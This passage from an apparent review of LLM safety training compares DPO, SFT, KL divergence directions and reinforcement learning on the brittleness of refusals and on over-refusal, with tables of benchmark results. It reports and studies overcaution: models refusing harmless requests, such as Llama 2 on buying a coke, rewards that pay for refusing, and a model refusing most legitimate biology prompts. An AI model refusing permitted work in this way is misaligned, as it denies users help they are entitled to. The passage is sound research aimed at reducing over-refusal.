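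Some reports of displacement describe a milder effect. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, DPO's implicit reward for the chosen reply rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the reward for the rejected reply reached −25. If this is the usual DPO reward, a positive value means that the chosen reply was still more likely than in the reference model, so the effect is not displacement by Razin's definition.

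Preventing displacement can also lower scores for general alignment. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compared plain DPO with two earlier fixes, one of which adds a likelihood term. On two measures of general alignment, plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77, and both fixes scored about half that. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where many replies are about equally good. It matters more where few replies are acceptable, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for DPO's poor results in mathematics.

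### One teacher and three divergences

The multilingual experiments are the cleanest test of how KL direction affects brittle refusals. Qin and colleagues used one model as both teacher and student. They gave the student a harmful request in some language. They gave the teacher the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in the student's language, which made the teacher's replies much safer. They then had the student generate its own replies and trained it to match the teacher's token probabilities on them.

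Training used requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered these and six other languages. The researchers ran the method with three divergences, keeping the teacher and the prompts the same. The table gives the average failure rate, in percent, over all ten languages.

| Divergence | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA-3-8B, MultiJail | LLaMA-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
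|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.68 | 22.08 | 21.21 | 15.82 |
| Forward KL | 12.79 | 9.53 | 2.67 | 3.84 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 10.85 | 8.02 | 2.38 | 2.62 |
| Reverse KL | 10.04 | 7.62 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

Reverse KL, the mode-seeking direction, did best in all four columns and forward KL did worst, so mode-seeking gave refusals that carried over better to other languages. This is evidence against premise 4. But the choice of direction had a modest effect. Forward KL achieved 76% to 97% of reverse KL's improvement, so most of the gain came from the teacher.

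The Qwen figures are hard to interpret because the failure rate includes invalid replies, such as meaningless text, as well as unsafe ones. In Swahili, 61% of Qwen's replies on MultiJail were invalid after training with reverse KL, and only 7% were unsafe. Those invalid replies account for about 6 of the 10.04 points in the ten-language average. The paper doesn't separate invalid from unsafe replies for the other divergences, so forward KL's extra 2.75 points could come largely from invalid Swahili replies.

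Invalid replies were negligible for LLaMA. On MultiJail, LLaMA's gap between forward and reverse KL is about 20 replies out of 3,150, which could be chance. The gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is about 100 replies out of 5,000, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the paper reports only one figure for each divergence.

The test also reverses only half of the divergence. For whole replies, the reverse KL from a student $\pi_S$ to a teacher $\pi_T$ is

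$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. Forward KL swaps student and teacher in both places, so that the teacher also writes the replies. In this test the student wrote them under all three divergences, and only the comparison at each token changed. A separate experiment changed the writer and kept reverse KL at each token. With the teacher's replies, failure rates were lower in three of the four columns and higher in the other, mostly by about a point or less.

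The loss's token weighting mattered about as much as the direction of the KL divergence. The loss gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student gives little probability to the teacher's preferred token. Removing these weights while keeping reverse KL raised the failure rates by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Without them, reverse KL did worse on MultiJail with LLaMA than forward KL did in the main comparison.

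The result also conflicts with the earlier self-distillation test on Qwen3-0.6B, in which forward KL suppressed harmful replies the most. The models, teachers and languages all differed, so the better KL direction may depend on the setting.

Qin and colleagues also trained four models by SFT and DPO on the same multilingual requests. GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe reply to each request. DPO used both replies, while SFT used only the safe one. The table gives failure rates on MultiJail, in percent.

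| Model | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.26 | 15.59 | 14.13 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.68 | 17.08 | 19.53 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 22.03 | 26.03 | 18.70 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.21 | 8.48 | 8.44 |

Neither DPO nor SFT was consistently less brittle. DPO did better on two models, SFT on one, and they tied on the fourth. All the DPO pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful reply, the kind of pair least likely to cause displacement.

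### Reinforcement learning for safer reasoning

Turning on a model's reasoning mode can make it less safe. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and on. On questions about deception, its safety score fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when it reasoned before answering.

They then compared SFT with reinforcement learning as ways to make reasoning models safer. Both methods used prompts from STAR-1, a set of safety examples with written reasoning. SFT trained the model to copy that reasoning, while reinforcement learning had the model write its own and rewarded it with scores from a reward model. They also tried SFT on two other safety datasets, R2D-R1 and SafeChain. In the table, a higher score means a safer model.

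| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning was the safest in every column, but it led SFT on the same prompts by only 0.02 to 0.07, while changing the SFT dataset moved the scores by 0.22 to 0.39. SFT's benefit also depended on whether the examples suited the model. SFT on STAR-1, whose reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It raised the score by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite, which has a different architecture and started from a higher score.

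Jia and colleagues argue that using the same prompts isolates the effect of the training method, but the training information also differed because one model learned from written reasoning and the other from a reward model's judgments. The tests may also favour reinforcement learning. AttaQ uses another reward model for scoring, which may share preferences with the one used in training. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The study included no targeted attacks and no model above 8 billion parameters, so it is only indirect evidence about small changes in wording.

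One measurement bears on whether commitment makes a model less safe. The researchers took passages of reasoning from the original DeepSeek model and measured how uncertain each trained version was at words such as "wait" and "but", where the reasoning might change course. On harmful prompts, the average entropy at these words was 0.24 for the original model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems it was 3.12, 2.73 and 3.00. The model trained with reinforcement learning was therefore more committed than the SFT model on harmful prompts, though less committed on mathematics, and it was slightly safer.

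## Refusals of harmless requests

Premise 4 also covers harmless requests. If a model has learned to refuse whenever a few alarming words appear, it will also refuse people who use those words innocently. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request". Both training on scores and imitation can produce such a model, and the result depends heavily on whether training gives any credit for helping.

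### How XSTest measures over-refusal

The coke question is one of 250 harmless questions in *XSTest*, a test suite by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). The questions resemble harmful ones in ten ways, such as by using words with two meanings or figures of speech, or by asking about violence in video games. The suite also has 200 harmful counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". These help identify models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

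The researchers read each reply and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A model partially refuses if, for example, it calls killing time at an airport unsafe but then suggests ways to pass the time. Later studies differ in whether they count partial refusals, so their refusal rates aren't always comparable.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full refusal |
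|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14% with no further training, so these rates don't measure the effect of training alone. GPT-4 fully refused as many harmful questions as Llama 2 did without its system prompt, but fewer than half as many harmless ones. A given level of safety therefore doesn't require a fixed amount of over-refusal.

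Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to words such as "killing" without accounting for the rest of the sentence. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but couldn't check because the developers hadn't released the data. XSTest contains only short English questions, so a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour on longer requests or in other languages.

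### When refusing everything pays

Suppose a model can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests that contain the word "kill", and one in five of these requests is harmful. The reward is 1 for any safe reply and 0 for a harmful one, with no credit for helping. A refusal therefore always earns 1, while an answer earns 0.8 on average. If the reference model refuses 10% of these requests, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective refuses 45% of them at β = 0.1, 86% at β = 0.05 and nearly all at β = 0.01. With a forward-KL penalty, it refuses 59%, 78% and 96%, so changing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't remove the incentive to refuse.

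Now suppose that refusing a harmless request earns 0. A refusal then earns 0.2 on average and an answer 0.8, and at β = 0.1 the model refuses only 0.03% of these requests. But a fifth of them are harmful, and the model answers those too. To refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, it has to use the rest of the sentence, which it can learn to do only if training includes both kinds.

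Rewards used in practice can favour refusal by design or by accident. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for a model that handles images and text. On requests labelled ambiguous, refusing earned 2.0 points and answering 0.5, whatever the image showed. Refusing earned 6 points more than answering on clearly harmful requests and 3 points less on harmless ones. If a request could be either of these two kinds, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that the request is harmful exceeds one in three. A revised reward lowered the score for refusing an ambiguous request to −0.2.

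*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) unintentionally includes an example of a judge model rewarding the refusal of a harmless request. The judge had instructions to prefer helpful replies in borderline cases, but it ranked the refusal second among four replies. The refusal earned 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the best reply and 0.5 for the worst.

A model can learn the same rule from SFT examples. If 95% of the training requests containing "kill" are refused, and the model uses only that word, it minimises its loss by refusing 95% of such requests. Reward training with a weak penalty instead pushes the model towards always refusing or never refusing them. This difference supports premise 4 when the reward favours refusal, but when it favours helping, reward training produces less over-refusal than SFT.

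The proportion of refusals in the training data also affects SFT in practice. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, four of the six models fully answered more harmless XSTest questions when the data combined the same refusals with a larger number of ordinary conversations. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of these questions fully answered rose from 12.4% to 24.0%.

Over-refusal may partly predate fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces it to pretraining, which leaves models with similar internal representations of toxic requests and requests that only look toxic. When a model then learns to refuse toxic requests, the refusals carry over to the harmless ones.

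### SFT, GRPO and PPO compared

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models for safety by SFT and by reinforcement learning. It measured over-refusal on 300 harmless requests, a third of them from XSTest, counting any reply short of full compliance as a refusal. It also tested sensitivity to format by removing the template (the standard markers and instructions around a request) and measuring how far the rate of safe replies to harmful requests fell. A large drop means safety depends on formatting, much as a shallow refusal depends on its opening words.

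The table shows both measures for ordinary training and for the researchers' method. The 7B and 14B models are versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model and training | Over-refusal, ordinary | Over-refusal, new method | Format drop in points, ordinary | Format drop in points, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 48.67% | 33.67% | 12.83 | 3.57 |
| 7B, GRPO | 74.33% | 31.00% | 6.54 | 3.63 |
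| 7B, PPO | 79.33% | 34.67% | 17.41 | 5.73 |
| 14B, SFT | 45.00% | 22.67% | 7.55 | 3.97 |
| 14B, GRPO | 42.33% | 20.33% | 11.65 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 43.00% | 27.67% | 15.81 | 12.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 34.00% | 18.67% | 13.46 | 5.38 |

Before safety training, the three models refused 1.67%, 3.00% and 12.33% of the harmless requests. The 7B results fit premise 4, since both reinforcement learning methods caused far more over-refusal than SFT. But GRPO and SFT were about equal at 14B, and GRPO caused less over-refusal than SFT on Qwen3-4B. The methods have no consistent order on format sensitivity either. At 7B, the model trained with GRPO was less sensitive to format than the one trained with SFT, and the one trained with PPO was more sensitive.

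The SFT training data had 1,000 harmful prompts with written replies, while GRPO's had about 400 harmful prompts from other sources. The ordinary runs apparently included no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have received the full safety score. GRPO's KL weight was only 0.001, too low to restrain the model. During the ordinary GRPO run, over-refusal kept rising after the reward had almost reached its maximum.

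Liu and colleagues trained the model on harmless requests that contain the words most responsible for refusals. To find those words, they masked each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request around the most influential words, and a judge rewarded helpful replies to these requests during reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained the model to give the same safe reply when it can't see the template.

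An ablation on the 7B model shows that the parts fix different problems.

| GRPO training, 7B | Over-refusal | Format drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.33% | 6.54 |
| With harmless requests only | 28.67% | 12.94 |
| With format training only | 70.00% | 2.64 |
| With both | 31.00% | 3.63 |

The harmless requests account for the whole fall in over-refusal, and they also made the model more sensitive to format. Building them around the influential words helped, but less than including harmless requests at all. Under SFT, over-refusal fell from 48.67% to 35.33% with harmless requests built around random words, and to 28.00% with ones built around the influential words.

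A paired test gives direct evidence that sensitive words trigger refusals. Each of 150 harmful requests was paired with a harmless one that kept the sensitive words. The model trained with ordinary GRPO replied safely to 98.67% of the harmful requests but refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. The model trained with the new method replied safely to 98.00% of the harmful requests and refused 32.67% of the harmless ones. The improvement may be smaller on other requests, because the harmless requests came from the same procedure as the new method's training data.

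Other 7B models in the study varied even more within each objective. RealSafe-R1, which another team trained by SFT, refused 69.00% of the harmless requests. TARS, the reinforcement learning method from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), refused only 12.33%, though it gave safe replies to 79.00% of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning therefore produced both the lowest over-refusal rate among the safety-trained models and the highest, PPO's 79.33%. The TARS paper also reports that giving SFT more computation didn't improve the balance between safety and over-refusal.

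### DPO and SFT compared

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft a summary of their answer, check it against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. They taught this method, called Answer-Then-Check, by SFT or GRPO. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model answered. STAIR-DPO is another team's preference-trained model.

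| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.60% | 94.40% |
| STAIR-DPO | 64.00% | 58.40% (on the older Qwen2-7B) |
| Answer-Then-Check, SFT | 97.20% | 96.40% |
| Answer-Then-Check, GRPO | 99.20% | 99.60% |

The DPO and SFT models also learned from different data and in different formats, so the gap between them is weaker support for premise 4 than it appears. More than half of the 80,426 Answer-Then-Check examples were harmless requests, many of them worded like attacks. RealSafe-R1, an SFT model, answered only 51.60% of the XSTest questions in the same study, fewer than either DPO model. The GRPO models answered the most, and their reward gave explicit credit for not refusing harmless requests. On Llama, GRPO also made the model more resistant to attacks than SFT did, including when scored by judges not used in the reward.

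Adding DPO after SFT can raise or lower over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a Hausa model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after SFT and 11.0% after DPO, while still refusing every harmful one. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 22.0% to 31.3% for a Llama model and lowered it from 18.6% to 13.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Olmo 3's developers found that the model refused fewer harmless requests after DPO than after SFT.

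The preference pairs help determine whether DPO makes a model refuse more or less. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) included pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt beats a refusal, so DPO directly lowers the probability of over-refusal. Training on general preferences can also reduce refusals of harmful prompts. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, cut refusals on three sets of harmful prompts by an average of 9.1 percentage points in one model and 6.8 in another.

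Pang and colleagues kept the objective fixed and changed the data. When they replaced plain refusals and ordinary conversations with their safe-role data, Llama3.1-8B fully answered 54.0% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 30.0%, and Gemma2-2B fully answered 42.0%, up from 24.4%.

### Credit for partial and safe help

Many requests have both legitimate and harmful uses, so neither a full answer nor a bare refusal is a good reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material, the model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with more suspicious wording. Training it to judge the user's apparent intent had made both its answers and its refusals depend on phrasing.

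OpenAI's alternative, which it used in GPT-5, judges the reply instead. One reward model scores the safety $s$ of the reply and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can get credit for helpfulness by doing the task, or by explaining why the model can't and offering a safe alternative. Suppose a full answer has $h = 1$, general safe guidance has $h = 0.6$ and a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$. Each reply gets a reward equal to its $h$, except that a full answer gets 0 if it is completely unsafe. A model that can't tell whether the full answer is safe does best to give it when the chance that it is unsafe is below 40%, and to give the guidance otherwise. A bare refusal is never the best choice, because the guidance always gets a higher reward.

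To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data the same. Human reviewers then compared the two models' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%.

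The result for over-refusal is more modest. In a larger test with automatic graders, helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless prompts, but by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. That scale scores a bare refusal lowest and gives credit for safe alternatives, which the new training rewards. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the SFT examples changed too. The earlier method taught the model to comply or refuse, while the new examples taught three kinds of reply (a direct answer, limited safe guidance, and a refusal with alternatives).

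Safe-completion training changes the reward and leaves the direction of the KL divergence unchanged. Replacing $r$ with $h \cdot s$ in the RLHF formula moves the target's probability from bare refusals to safe, useful replies, and either direction of KL can approximate this new target. Imitation can teach the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues included 524 self-harm examples with supportive replies in their SFT data. On 153 test prompts about self-harm, judge models preferred the resulting models' replies to a plain refusal in 88% to 95% of comparisons. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, through both SFT and RLHF.

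*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) changes the reward in another way, by rewarding a model both for exploring potentially harmful lines of thought in its reasoning and for ending with a safe reply. This reduced over-refusal on ambiguous prompts without making the model less safe, and the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest over-refusal of the many models compared. The method needed rewards for the reasoning as well as for the final reply.

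Over-refusal remained common in sensitive fields in 2026. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology research prompts, and three of them refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not increase with risk. The test can't show whether these refusals came from the training objective, the reward or the developer's policy on biology.
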